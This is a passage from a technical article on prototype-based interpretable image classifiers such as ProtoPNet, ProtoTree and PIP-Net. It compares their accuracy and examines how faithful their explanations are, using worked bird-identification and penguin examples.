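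Chen and colleagues rely on the cluster cost to keep the moves short, but for each photograph that cost acts only on the nearest prototype of the correct species. A prototype that is never the nearest could end up far from every training patch.

The assumption of zero weights between species is a minor limitation for the first projection because, as shown above, the fixed weights of 1 and −0.5 rank the species exactly as weights of 1 and 0 would. They make every lead 1.5 times as large, so the required lead becomes about 21 to 24. However, Chen and colleagues can repeat the three stages, and any later projection would start from refitted weights that the theorem does not cover.

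The theorem's bound is also looser than it needs to be. A prototype of the correct species loses similarity only if it moves away from z, and under the same conditions it loses at most log(1 + δ). For δ = 0.5 that is 0.41, half of the 0.81 per prototype that the theorem allows. When δ is close to zero, the conditions permit almost no movement, but Δ is still 6.9. Many predictions with smaller leads probably survive projection, but the theorem does not prove this. The third stage, which refits the weights to the projected prototypes, is the more practical safeguard.

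### Why the bird is a red-bellied woodpecker

To show a prototype to a user, Chen and colleagues run its source photograph through the network and take the 7 by 7 map of that prototype's similarity scores. They enlarge the map to the size of the photograph, find the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel with a score in the top 5%, and crop the photograph to that rectangle. They use the same procedure to mark the matching region in a new photograph.

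Their main worked example is a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. For each species, they show the three prototypes with the highest similarity scores. This table compares the correct species with the red-cockaded woodpecker:

| Prototype's species | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
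| Red-cockaded | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |

The first red-bellied prototype matches the bird's head and the second matches its wing. All the weights are close to 1, so they barely change the comparison in this example. The totals over all prototypes are 32.736 for red-bellied and 16.886 for red-cockaded.

This explanation is much easier to follow than the digit classifier's. A high score means a close match and adds points to the species in the picture, so the most similar prototype has the most direct influence instead of the least.

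However, the three rows for the red-bellied woodpecker add up to only 16.929 points, or 52% of its total, and the rows for the red-cockaded woodpecker add up to 41% of its total. The remaining points come from the other seven prototypes of each species and from any weights between species that are not quite zero, so a user cannot check the totals from the table alone.

The softmax turns the lead of 15.85 points into odds of more than seven million to one for red-bellied over red-cockaded. One of the conference's reviewers asked Chen and colleagues whether the similarity scores relate meaningfully to the prediction's confidence. There is good reason to doubt that such odds are a meaningful measure of confidence, because the network adds the points for its prototypes as if each were separate evidence, even though two prototypes can match the same patch of the same head.

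### 400,000 weights

With 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, the linear layer has 400,000 weights, compared with 150 in the digit classifier. Only 2,000 of the 400,000 weights link a prototype to its own species.

If the other 398,000 weights were exactly zero, each species' logit would depend on ten scores and could be checked with ten multiplications. Chen and colleagues describe those weights only as approximately zero. If each were 0.001 and the average similarity score were 0.5, the 1,990 prototypes of other species would add about one point to every logit. If the small weights differ between species, they could together determine which of two species with similar logits is chosen, even if each weight is too small to appear in an explanation.

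Even with exact zeros, a user would have to compare 200 totals to verify the predicted class. Another reviewer asked Chen and colleagues how they chose ten prototypes per species, and said that people probably look at fewer than ten regions when they identify something. Later researchers measured how many of the scores are needed to determine a prediction.

The final step therefore uses a simple rule but takes long to follow in practice. It is almost a vote, in which each prototype counts mainly towards its own species and the learned weights make only small corrections. Most of the difficulty comes from the number of prototypes. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (2026), Moffett, Willard and colleagues described networks of this kind as hard to comprehend for that reason. The group includes Alina Barnett and Cynthia Rudin, who also worked on ProtoPNet.

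### Accuracy in 2019

To measure how much accuracy ProtoPNet loses by using prototypes, Chen and colleagues trained each of the six encoders twice on the same enlarged training set, once inside ProtoPNet and once as an ordinary network. They report accuracies averaged over three runs on photographs cropped to the bird.

| Encoder | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
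| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than ordinary networks with the same encoder for both VGG encoders, and less accurate for the other four. Across all six, its accuracy was lower by less than one percentage point on average, but the best ordinary network beat the best single ProtoPNet by about two points.

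The gain with VGG-16 also depends on the baseline. In 2018, Chen and colleagues reported 74.5% for their network on cropped photographs, compared with 76.4% for an ordinary VGG-16, a figure they took from another group's paper. In 2019, their improved network reached 76.1%, while an ordinary VGG-16 that they trained themselves reached only 74.6%. The improved ProtoPNet would still have been slightly behind the older baseline. Training both networks on the same data is a fairer comparison, but a difference of one or two points depends on how well each group trains its networks. Later groups that retrained ProtoPNet also got different accuracies.

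Users who follow the instructions in Chen and colleagues' code package crop the test photographs as well as the training ones, using rectangles that people drew around the birds. This makes the task easier than identifying birds in ordinary photographs. They also divide the photographs only into a training set and a test set, so anyone who keeps the best of several saved networks would have to choose it by its test accuracy, which would make the result look somewhat better than it should.

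Adding the logits of several ProtoPNets raises the accuracy further. A combination of three, with VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 as encoders, reached 84.8% on cropped photographs, and the best combination on uncropped photographs reached 80.8%. Chen and colleagues compared these results with published networks that highlight the important regions but show no similar cases. One of these, RA-CNN, reached 85.3% on uncropped photographs, so the combined ProtoPNet came close to the best networks of 2019 only on cropped photographs.

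The combined network still computes a weighted sum of similarity scores, so Chen and colleagues are right that it keeps the same interpretable form. But it has 30 prototypes per species, 6,000 prototypes in total and 1.2 million weights. The three encoders also have separate latent spaces, so a distance of 0.5 may not indicate the same degree of similarity in each. The combined network reaches 84.8% accuracy, but the explanation with ten prototypes per species applies only to the individual networks.

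### What a reader gains over a heat map

A heat map for an image of a woodpecker might highlight the bird's head. This shows where the evidence is, but the same map could result from a correct identification, confusion with another kind of woodpecker, or a network that responds to anything red. ProtoPNet highlights the head and also shows a head from a specific training image that the network treats as similar. Chen and colleagues present this as the main difference between their network and earlier ones that only mark important regions.

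Users can look at the training photograph and find reasons to disagree with the network. A birdwatcher might notice that the photograph is mislabelled, or that the birds in the two images have different bills. The birdwatcher can also see which part of the body each prototype covers and how many points it contributes. The network used these same points to make its prediction.

Similar cases can also be found with a network that only highlights regions, by taking the latent patch at a highlighted position and searching the training photographs for its nearest neighbour. But the network did not use that neighbour to reach its prediction. ProtoPNet's prediction depends on its prototypes, so changing one changes the similarity scores and can change the predicted species.

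Inspecting the prototypes can also reveal that a network relies on bad evidence. *This Looks Like That* trains ProtoPNet with species labels alone, so a prototype can represent anything that helps to identify a species, including its usual surroundings. *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) shows examples from a ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 encoder. The sooty albatross, the summer tanager and the Florida jay each have one prototype that focuses on the bird and another that captures the background. A network that recognises an albatross partly by the sea may do well on CUB but fail on a photograph of an albatross on land.

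Chen and colleagues observed that the training patches nearest to a background prototype usually come from several species, and they used this to remove such prototypes automatically. The method should remove a prototype of plain sky, which many species share. It is less likely to remove a prototype of a background that appears with only one species, which does more harm because the network can rely on it heavily.

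Readers cannot check some parts of the explanation by eye. The rectangle around a match makes it look as if the network compared only the pixels inside it, but a latent patch depends on a much larger area. In VGG-16, 13 convolutional layers and five steps that shrink the grid lie between the pixels and the 7 by 7 output, so each output position can depend on a square of up to 212 pixels on a side, almost the full width of the photograph. Pixels near the middle of the square usually have the most influence, so the rectangle is often a reasonable guide. But a patch labelled as the head can also contain information about the branch or the belly.

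The size of the rectangle doesn't show how precise the match is. The rectangle has to contain the top 5% of the pixels, so it covers at least about 2,500 of them, the area of a 50 by 50 square, whether the match is sharp or vague. If two separate parts of the bird have high scores, the rectangle covers both and everything between them. In 2018, Chen and colleagues recommended larger photographs, partly because each latent patch then covers a smaller share of the image. But their network for cropped photographs of 336 by 336 pixels reached 74.0% accuracy, half a point lower than with the smaller size, even though it had two more prototypes per species.

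As with whole photographs, the user cannot see why two patches are close. Two woodpecker heads might match because of their red feathers, the shape of the bill or the lighting. Later experiments tested whether the patches the network matches also look similar to people.

Even the formula for distance could have been different. A reviewer of the 2019 paper asked whether Chen and colleagues had tried anything other than the straight-line distance. Moffett and colleagues later replaced it with a similarity based on the angle between the patch and the prototype, and report that this makes ProtoPNet much less sensitive to the settings chosen before training. The two measures can disagree considerably. The lists (0.1, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.8) point in the same direction, so they match perfectly by angle, but the distance between them is 0.67 and their ProtoPNet similarity is only 1.17. A user looking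 at the two image regions would have no way to tell which result was better.

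## ProtoTree and PIP-Net, two attempts at a simpler final step

Computer scientist Meike Nauta and her co-authors designed two networks that simplify ProtoPNet's final step, which combines 2,000 similarity scores using 400,000 weights. ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a sequence of yes-or-no tests that identify the bird, as in the game "Guess Who?". PIP-Net keeps the sum, but training sets most of its weights to zero, and most of the scores are close to zero for any one photograph.

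### A tree with one prototype at each fork

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, placed the prototypes in a binary tree. The latent patches and prototypes are of the same kind as in ProtoPNet, but each fork of the tree has one prototype. The network finds the patch nearest to it, at distance d, and uses

P(present) = e⁻ᵈ

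as the probability that the photograph contains the prototype. "Present" leads to the right branch and "absent", with probability 1 − e⁻ᵈ, to the left.

During training, each photograph takes both branches at every fork, weighted by the probability of each branch. This soft routing lets gradient descent work, because a small change in a prototype causes a small change in the prediction. If the photograph took only one branch at each fork, most small changes would have no effect. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along the path to it. Each leaf holds a probability for every species, and the network's prediction is the average of these probabilities across all leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf.

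A tree of depth 3 has seven prototypes and eight leaves. In one illustration, Nauta and colleagues identify a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. If a photograph's nearest patches are at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5 from those three prototypes, and 1.0 from a crest prototype on another branch, the probabilities of "present" are 0.82, 0.74, 0.22 and 0.37.

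| Path | Species at the leaf | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red chest, black wing, no eye stripe | Scarlet tanager | 0.82 × 0.74 × 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Red chest, black wing, eye stripe | Vermilion flycatcher | 0.82 × 0.74 × 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Red chest, no black wing, no crest | Summer tanager | 0.82 × 0.26 × 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Red chest, no black wing, crest | Cardinal | 0.82 × 0.26 × 0.37 | 0.08 |
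| No red chest (four leaves) | Other species | 1 − 0.82 | 0.18 |

If every leaf is certain of its species, the network gives scarlet tanager a probability of 47%.

ProtoTree uses only a cross-entropy loss, without ProtoPNet's cluster and separation losses. Nauta and colleagues got worse results when gradient descent also adjusted the leaves, so they updated the leaves with a separate rule. Each leaf has a tally for every species, and each training photograph increases the tally for its own species. If the network gives the right species a probability of 0.4 and one leaf supplies 0.3 of that, the leaf's tally for that species grows by 0.75. A softmax turns the tallies into probabilities. Most leaves end up giving almost all the probability to one species or spreading it almost evenly over all 200.

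### From 511 prototypes to one path

The undecided leaves contribute very little, so Nauta and colleagues remove them after training. An entirely undecided leaf gives each species a probability of 0.5%, and they remove every leaf in which no species exceeds 1%. If they remove all the leaves below a fork, they also remove the fork's prototype. On CUB, a tree of height 9 starts with 511 prototypes and keeps about 202, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

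A binary tree has one more leaf than forks, so about 203 leaves remain for 200 species, and nearly every species has only one path. Trees of height 8 to 11 shrink to between 200 and 207 prototypes and reach 81.0% to 82.4% accuracy. A tree of height 7 has only 128 leaves, too few for 200 species, and reaches 41.8%.

ProtoTree still projects its prototypes onto real image patches, but only once, after pruning. By then the prototypes are so close to real patches, at an average distance of 0.002, that replacing them changes accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points. This is much more reassuring than relying on ProtoPNet's projection theorem. ProtoTree searches for each prototype's nearest patch only among photographs of species that can still be reached below that prototype's fork in the tree, so a user is less likely to see an unrelated bird.

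To give a short explanation, the network has to stop using all the leaves at once. Nauta and colleagues tried two ways of choosing a single path at test time:

| Method | Accuracy on CUB | Agreement with soft routing |
|---|---|---|
| Soft routing, all leaves | 82.20% | |
| Path to the most probable leaf | 82.19% | 99.9% |
| Turn right wherever P(present) exceeds 0.5 | 82.07% | 98.7% |

With either method, the path has 8.3 prototypes on average, ranging from three to nine. To find the most probable leaf, the network has to compare the photograph with all 202 prototypes, although the explanation shows only those on the path to that leaf. The other method is simpler because it compares the photograph only with the prototypes it shows. A user can repeat the whole decision by checking whether each distance is below 0.69, where e⁻ᵈ is 0.5. This method is about a tenth of a point less accurate,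 but the simplicity seems well worth it.

ProtoTree's 82.2% accuracy on birds is not directly comparable with the 79.2% that Nauta and colleagues quote for ProtoPNet. ProtoTree's encoder was a ResNet-50 already trained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, whereas ProtoPNet used a smaller ResNet-34 trained on everyday objects. On the other hand, Nauta and colleagues tested ProtoTree on uncropped photographs, which are harder to classify. On 196 models of car, where ProtoTree had no such specialised encoder, it led by only half a point, 86.6% to 86.1%. Averaging five trees raises the accuracy on birds to 87.2%, but a user then has up to 45 tests to read, from a total of 1,008 prototypes.

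### "This part is absent"

ProtoTree reintroduces reasoning from absent features, which Chen and colleagues had tried to keep out of ProtoPNet. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) object in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* that ProtoTree could classify a bird as a sparrow because the bird lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, even though many other species lack them too.

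Their example is an extreme case. Every fork in the tree has one branch for "present" and one for "absent", so half of the branches stand for absence, but only one leaf is reached without a "present" step. In one of Nauta and colleagues' examples, the path for a white-breasted nuthatch includes five matches, among them a white chest and a blue-grey wing. They also defend using absence, arguing that it reduces the number of prototypes and resembles how people reason. Field guides do distinguish some species by a missing mark.

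An absence is harder to check than a match. The user can check a match by comparing two image regions, but for an absence has only the prototype and the claim that nothing in the photograph comes close to it. The part may also be present but hidden. If leaves cover the wing of the scarlet tanager in the example, the black wing counts as absent and the hard path leads to summer tanager, even if the rest of the bird clearly matches scarlet tanager. ProtoPNet adds up ten scores per species, so it could recover from one missing part.

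The tree does make mistakes easier to trace, because a user can find the fork where the path went wrong. It can also reveal when the model relies on the background. One fork separated the gray catbird from the black tern by a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water around them. One of the nuthatch's five matches is also a patch of sky. Nauta and colleagues found that prototypes near the root were sometimes less clear than those near the leaves, probably because one patch has to divide many species into two groups. This is a problem for users because every explanation starts at the root.

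### PIP-Net turns channels into prototypes

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) suspected a deeper problem in how earlier networks learn prototypes. ProtoPNet's cluster cost pulls photographs of one class towards the same prototypes, whether or not they look alike. In their toy example, the two classes of drawing show happy and sad children, and the children are happy if the drawing contains a sun or a dog and sad otherwise. A network could classify these drawings perfectly with one prototype that matches both suns and dogs, but a person would find that prototype baffling.

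PIP-Net (Patch-based Intuitive Prototypes Network) uses each channel, meaning each place in a latent patch's list of numbers, as a prototype, so it has no separate list of prototypes. A softmax across the channels makes each patch's numbers add up to 1, so that they act as probabilities. For example, a patch with 0.9 in channel 12 belongs to prototype 12 with a probability of 90%. The network then takes each channel's highest value anywhere in the photograph as that prototype's presence score, between 0 and 1.

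The group first trains the encoder without any class labels. It makes two versions of each photograph by changing properties such as brightness, contrast and hue, while keeping the bird in nearly the same place. People would still see the same parts in both versions, so the two patches at a given position ought to belong to the same prototype. If z′ and z″ are those patches, the alignment loss is the average over all positions of

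−log(z′ · z″)

where the dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. With only three channels, some values are:

| Patch in version 1 | Patch in version 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.30 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.69 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0.9, 0) | 1.71 |

In the third row, the two patches are identical but still incur a loss because each is split between two prototypes. The loss therefore pushes the two patches to match each other and each patch to match a single prototype.

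The encoder could trivially satisfy the first loss by assigning every patch of every photograph to channel 1. A second loss prevents this by adding up each prototype's presence scores over a batch of photographs and penalising totals close to zero. The penalty is 2.3 for a total of 0.1, 0.04 for a total of 2, and almost zero for larger totals. Each prototype therefore has to appear somewhere in the batch, but a common one, such as sky, can appear in every photograph.

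Nauta and colleagues then add the class labels and train the whole network. To test the prototypes, they took the ten highest-scoring image patches for each prototype and measured how often these contained the same labelled body part. This share, which they call purity, was 93% for PIP-Net on CUB's test photographs, against 46% for ProtoPNet and 14% for ProtoTree. The low figure for ProtoTree suggests that it used fewer prototypes partly by letting one stand for several things.

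Aligning two versions of an image explains only part of PIP-Net's advantage. The 93% purity is for ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer encoder, and with a ResNet-50 it was 65%. After the first stage of training alone, purity was 60% with ConvNeXt-tiny and 29% with ResNet-50, so the class labels helped too. Purity is a narrow measure, since two patches can both contain a wing and still look different. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users often come across PIP-Net prototypes that do not express a clear idea.

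### The scoring sheet

PIP-Net multiplies the presence scores by learned weights and adds up the results for each species. None of the weights can be negative, so a prototype can only add points to a species. Nauta and colleagues compare this to a scoring sheet.

Suppose a sparrow and a finch both have a streaked breast, but only the sparrow has a white wing bar. Streaks are worth 1 point for sparrow and 2 for finch, and the wing bar is worth 2 points for sparrow and 0 for finch. A bird with both marks gets 3 points for sparrow and 2 for finch. A bird with streaks alone gets 1 point for sparrow and 2 for finch, so finch wins.

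In the second case, finch wins because the wing bar is missing, even though no weight is negative. The absence affects the result through the relative sizes of the positive weights. Any linear layer can be rewritten with non-negative weights, as ProtoPNet's starting weights can, because adding the same number to all of a prototype's weights does not change which species wins. Non-negative weights therefore limit PIP-Net's final step only in combination with sparsity.

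To make the weights sparse, Nauta and colleagues changed how training converts scores into probabilities. For three classes with scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, an ordinary softmax gives the second class 98.3%. The network then gains almost nothing by lowering the other scores, and useless weights survive. PIP-Net first replaces each score s by log(s² + 1), which turns the softmax into a simple proportion:

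probability of class k = (sₖ² + 1) / Σⱼ (sⱼ² + 1)

The second class now gets only 85%, so training can still lower the loss by shrinking the weights that raise the wrong classes' scores. Weights below 0.001 become exactly zero. The trained network classifies photographs using the plain scores, so a user can check them by hand.

*Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) lists 768 channels at the start of training for ConvNeXt-tiny and 2,048 for ResNet-50. The table's figures for weights per species follow from these counts and the share of weights that end up as zero, 99.3% and 99.7% respectively.

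| CUB results | ConvNeXt-tiny | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| Prototypes with a non-zero weight | 495 | 731 |
| Non-zero weights per species | about 5 | about 6 |
| Prototypes found per photograph, for any species | 10 | 12 |
| Prototypes found per photograph, for the predicted species | 4 | 5 |

With ConvNeXt-tiny, PIP-Net's final step has about 1,100 non-zero weights, while ProtoPNet has 2,000 between prototypes and their own species alone. Nauta and colleagues compare PIP-Net's ten prototypes per prediction with 2,000 for ProtoPNet, whose similarity scores never reach zero. This fairly counts every prototype that contributes to the scores, but a user who looks only at the predicted species would see four prototypes in PIP-Net and ten in ProtoPNet, a much smaller difference.

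With a ResNet-50 trained on iNaturalist, PIP-Net and ProtoTree are equally accurate, so the extra two points come with the newer encoder. On PartImageNet, a collection of photographs of 158 kinds of object, PIP-Net reached 85% accuracy, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt. Nauta and colleagues did little tuning for that dataset, so more tuning might narrow the gap.

### Abstaining

Unlike ProtoPNet, PIP-Net can give every species a score near zero, which a user can take to mean that the image belongs to none of them. It can also give high scores to both "cat" and "dog" if a picture shows both animals, although each of its training pictures showed only one.

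This isn't guaranteed, because the softmax makes the channel values at each position sum to 1, so a patch of a car door must be assigned to some mixture of bird prototypes and unused channels. The species scores stay low only if the patch is assigned to channels that have no weight for any species, or is spread across so many channels that none matters. The network ignores presence scores below 0.1, which helps in the second case.

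Nauta and colleagues tested this by setting a threshold for each class so that the network accepted 95% of the familiar images. The version trained on birds then accepted 1.1% of car photographs and 8.1% of cat and dog photographs. The version trained on pets accepted 0.9% of the cars and 12.9% of the birds. These results are good, but someone has to choose the threshold, and cars are easy to tell from birds. A birdwatcher would more often need a warning about a species missing from the training set, which the experiment did not test.

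### What PIP-Net gave up

The main feature lost in PIP-Net is projection, which replaces a prototype's vector with a patch from a real photograph. PIP-Net stores no such vectors because, as *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) points out, it has no separate prototype layer like ProtoPNet's. To show a prototype, Nauta and colleagues display the ten training patches with the highest presence scores.

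ProtoPNet shows the user the same patch that it compares with a new photograph. PIP-Net shows ten patches to illustrate what makes the channel respond, but never compares the new photograph with them. Some prototypes are so rare that fewer than ten patches match them well, so weaker matches fill the remaining places. The user has to infer what the patches have in common and trust that the channel responds to the same feature in the new photograph. PIP-Net is therefore closer to a concept-based network that illustrates its concepts with pictures instead of naming them.

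PIP-Net's prototypes are also no longer specific to one class. With ConvNeXt-tiny, each prototype counts towards about two species on average. The presence score records whether a part appears but not how often, so PIP-Net cannot separate classes that differ only in the number of identical parts.

A short list of prototypes is practical to inspect. Nauta, van Keulen and colleagues (2023) applied PIP-Net to images of fractures and skin cancer, and reported that the prototypes made it easy to find wrong labels and unwanted text in X-rays.

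### Sharing prototypes between species

*ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) keeps ProtoPNet's sum but reduces the number of prototypes by letting species share them. It starts from a trained ProtoPNet and repeatedly merges prototypes that give nearly the same scores to the training photographs, even when they lie far apart in the latent space. In one case, it merged 18 prototypes from 17 species into a single prototype for a belly brighter than the wings. When 57 people compared pairs chosen this way with pairs close in the latent space, they found the pairs with similar scores more consistent in 195 of 285 answers and the close pairs more consistent in 61. With a ResNet-34, going from 2,000 prototypes to 400 left an accuracy of 74.7%, which is clearly lower than the full ProtoPNet's but higher than the 72.6% of a ProtoPNet trained with 400 from the start.

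ProtoPool (Rymarczyk et al., 2021) learns during training which species share prototypes. Each species has up to ten slots, and each slot starts as an even mixture of all the prototypes in a common pool. Training gradually narrows the mixture to a single prototype, and a penalty keeps two slots of one species from ending up with the same one. ProtoPool also changes the similarity score by subtracting the average value over the photograph from the highest, which discourages prototypes that match large areas of background. Using a ResNet-34 and 202 prototypes for 200 species, it reached 80.3% accuracy, slightly more than ProtoPNet reached with 1,655 prototypes.

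With the same kind of encoder and 202 prototypes each, ProtoPool reached 85.5% accuracy and ProtoTree 82.2%. ProtoPool is probably more accurate at least partly because it adds up evidence instead of following one path. But its explanations are longer, since checking a prediction still means comparing 200 totals, each the sum of up to ten scores. It also gives up class-specific cases, because species can share prototypes. If all the slots are in use, each prototype serves ten species on average. A close match with a yellow breast supports every species that shares that prototype, and the patch shown may come from a different species.

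### SIC and whole images again

*SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) simplified the final step further by returning to whole images. Its network represents each class by three support vectors, the encoder's outputs for three real training photographs. To choose these photographs, it sorts the encoded photographs of each class into three clusters after every pass through the training data and takes the one nearest the centre of each cluster. To compute a class's logit, it adds up the input image's similarities to the three support vectors, divides the sum by a constant and adds a fixed number, with no learned weights between the similarities and the classes.

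The similarity is the length of the encoded input times the squared cosine of its angle with the support vector. The squared cosine is 1 when the directions match exactly and 0.25 when they are 60 degrees apart. Since the length is the same for every class, the class with the largest total of squared cosines wins. This is close to a plain vote, with three graded votes per class. The method also keeps class-specific cases and a form of projection, both of which PIP-Net lacks.

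Users no longer get separate scores for parts such as the head or the wing. To show what matters in each photograph, Wolf and colleagues use a B-cos encoder, a network whose calculation for a given input reduces to multiplying the pixels by one table of weights. The pixels' contributions therefore add up exactly to the class's score, apart from the fixed number. In one support photograph for "TV/monitor", much of the contribution came from a keyboard, so the network had learned to rely partly on an object that often appears with monitors. However, the weights change with every input, and Wolf and colleagues treat them as fixed when proving that the explanations are faithful. So the maps divide up the present score but do not predict how it would change if the pixels changed.

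On cropped CUB photographs, SIC reached 79.8%, within ProtoPNet's range. On 120 breeds of dog, it reached 83.5%, compared with 87.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. ProtoPNet scored 49.2% on the dogs with the training settings from its own code and 74.7% with settings from a later paper, so its low score reflects tuning as much as the use of prototypes.

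## How many prototypes settle a prediction

ProtoTree's hard path shows a user every test that led to the prediction, but a ProtoPNet explanation usually shows only about ten of the 2,000 similarity scores that the network adds up in its final step. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, measured how many scores a user would need to see to guarantee the predicted class. The average was 239 for bird photographs from CUB. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the measurement to four other kinds of network, whose averages on the same dataset ranged from 18 to 95.

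### Two penguins with the same explanation

The 2025 paper introduces the problem with an invented network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has five prototypes, and one photograph gets these scores:

| Prototype | Similarity score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
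| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Emperor gets 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 points and royal gets 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network predicts royal. If the explanation shows only the top prototype, the user sees a royal penguin's beak with a score of 8 and can infer that no other prototype scored higher.

A second photograph has scores of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, in the same order. The royal beak again has the highest score, 8, so the explanation is identical. But emperor now gets 60 + 70 + 7 = 137 points and royal still gets 115, so the network predicts emperor.

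Showing the top two prototypes for the first photograph removes the ambiguity. The second-highest score is 3, for the emperor's neck patch, so the three scores the user can't see are at most 3. Royal's lead is smallest when the emperor's beak scores 3, the back and belly score 3, and the royal crest scores 0. Emperor then has 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 points and royal has 15 + 80 = 95. If the back and belly also scored 0, royal would drop to 80, but emperor would have at most 60.

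The neck patch counts towards emperor, so it is an odd part of an explanation of why the bird is a royal penguin. It helps only because its low score sets an upper limit on all the scores ranked below it. The royal beak alone would be enough if the user also knew that every other score was below about 3.6.

### What makes an explanation sufficient

In logic-based work on explanation, an abductive explanation is a condition that the input satisfies and that guarantees the same class for every other input that satisfies it. For images, earlier researchers usually used the condition that certain pixels keep their values, which guarantees the class whatever values the other pixels take. Finding such a set of pixels generally takes a lot of computation, and a person can learn very little from scattered pixels.

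Soria and colleagues state the condition in terms of the encoder's output instead, and call the result an abductive latent explanation. If f is the encoder and c is the class predicted for the original image, the explanation is sufficient when

for every image x, if f(x) satisfies the condition, the network assigns x to c.

Soria and colleagues interpret a ProtoPNet explanation as a list of top-scoring prototypes, with the condition that the listed prototypes have exactly the scores given and no other prototype scores higher than the lowest score in the list. In their woodpecker example, Chen and colleagues show the best matches for each species separately, so the user has no such limit on the remaining scores.

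The top-k algorithm finds the shortest sufficient list of this kind:

1. Sort the prototypes by score and add the highest one that is not yet in the list. Call its score t.
2. For each rival class, construct the worst case. A prototype outside the list gets a score of t if its weight for the rival is at least as large as its weight for the predicted class, and 0 otherwise.
3. Rule out the rival if the predicted class still wins in this worst case.
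4. Repeat until no rivals remain.

Because the final step is a weighted sum, the worst case for each rival is easy to compute. The difference between the two logits is

rival − predicted = Σ (rival's weight − predicted class's weight) × score

plus a constant in networks that have one. Each term depends on a single score, so the algorithm can choose the worst value for each prototype independently. In the 2026 experiments, this took about one second per CUB photograph for ProtoPNet.

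Chen and colleagues' red-bellied woodpecker example shows why the lists become so long. The three prototypes they display for the correct species contribute 16.9 points, and the lowest of their scores is 3.89. From those three alone, the user can't rule out that another species has all ten of its prototypes at 3.89, which would give it 38.9 points with weights of 1. If we ignore the small weights between species, the list must continue until ten times its lowest score is less than the points it already contains for the woodpecker. It must also include every prototype from any other species that scores above that lowest score.

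### The lists for ProtoPNet

For their 2025 experiments, Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of prototypes in a sufficient top-k list.

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy | All predictions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 98% | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 90% | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
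| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 83% | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 37 | 82% | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB | 200 | 84% | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 102 | 72% | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 62% | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Only the digits need fewer than ten prototypes on average to settle a prediction. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, a prediction needs about 90% of all the prototypes. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all ProtoPNet explanations of the original kind are "misleading, or optimistic".

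Even if "misleading" means only "not sufficient", the averages do not fully support "nearly all". Correctly classified cars need 12.3 prototypes on average, but ten could still be enough for most cars if a few need very many. For CUB, the average is 239, so it is much more plausible that ten are rarely enough.

Wrong predictions need longer lists than correct ones on all six datasets where the sample included wrong predictions. Soria and colleagues suggest using list length as a sign of uncertainty. This is reasonable because wrong predictions are often narrow wins, which take more scores to secure. But the winning class's lead in logits is already available without a list, and the paper does not test whether list length predicts errors better than that lead.

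### Using distances to rule out impossible scores

The top-k algorithm allows for combinations of scores that cannot occur together. A patch that nearly coincides with one prototype cannot also be close to a prototype on the other side of the latent space. Two variants in the 2025 paper use this fact. Each entry in their lists pairs one latent patch with one prototype and gives the distance between them.

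The first variant uses the triangle inequality. Suppose a patch is 0.2 from one prototype, and that prototype is 2 from another. The patch must then be between 1.8 and 2.2 from the second prototype, so its similarity to that prototype is between 0.19 and 0.27. The distances between prototypes are the same for every photograph, so one close match bounds a patch's similarity to all the other prototypes. However, a prototype's overall score is its highest similarity to any patch, so the algorithm must bound the similarity for every patch before it can bound that score.

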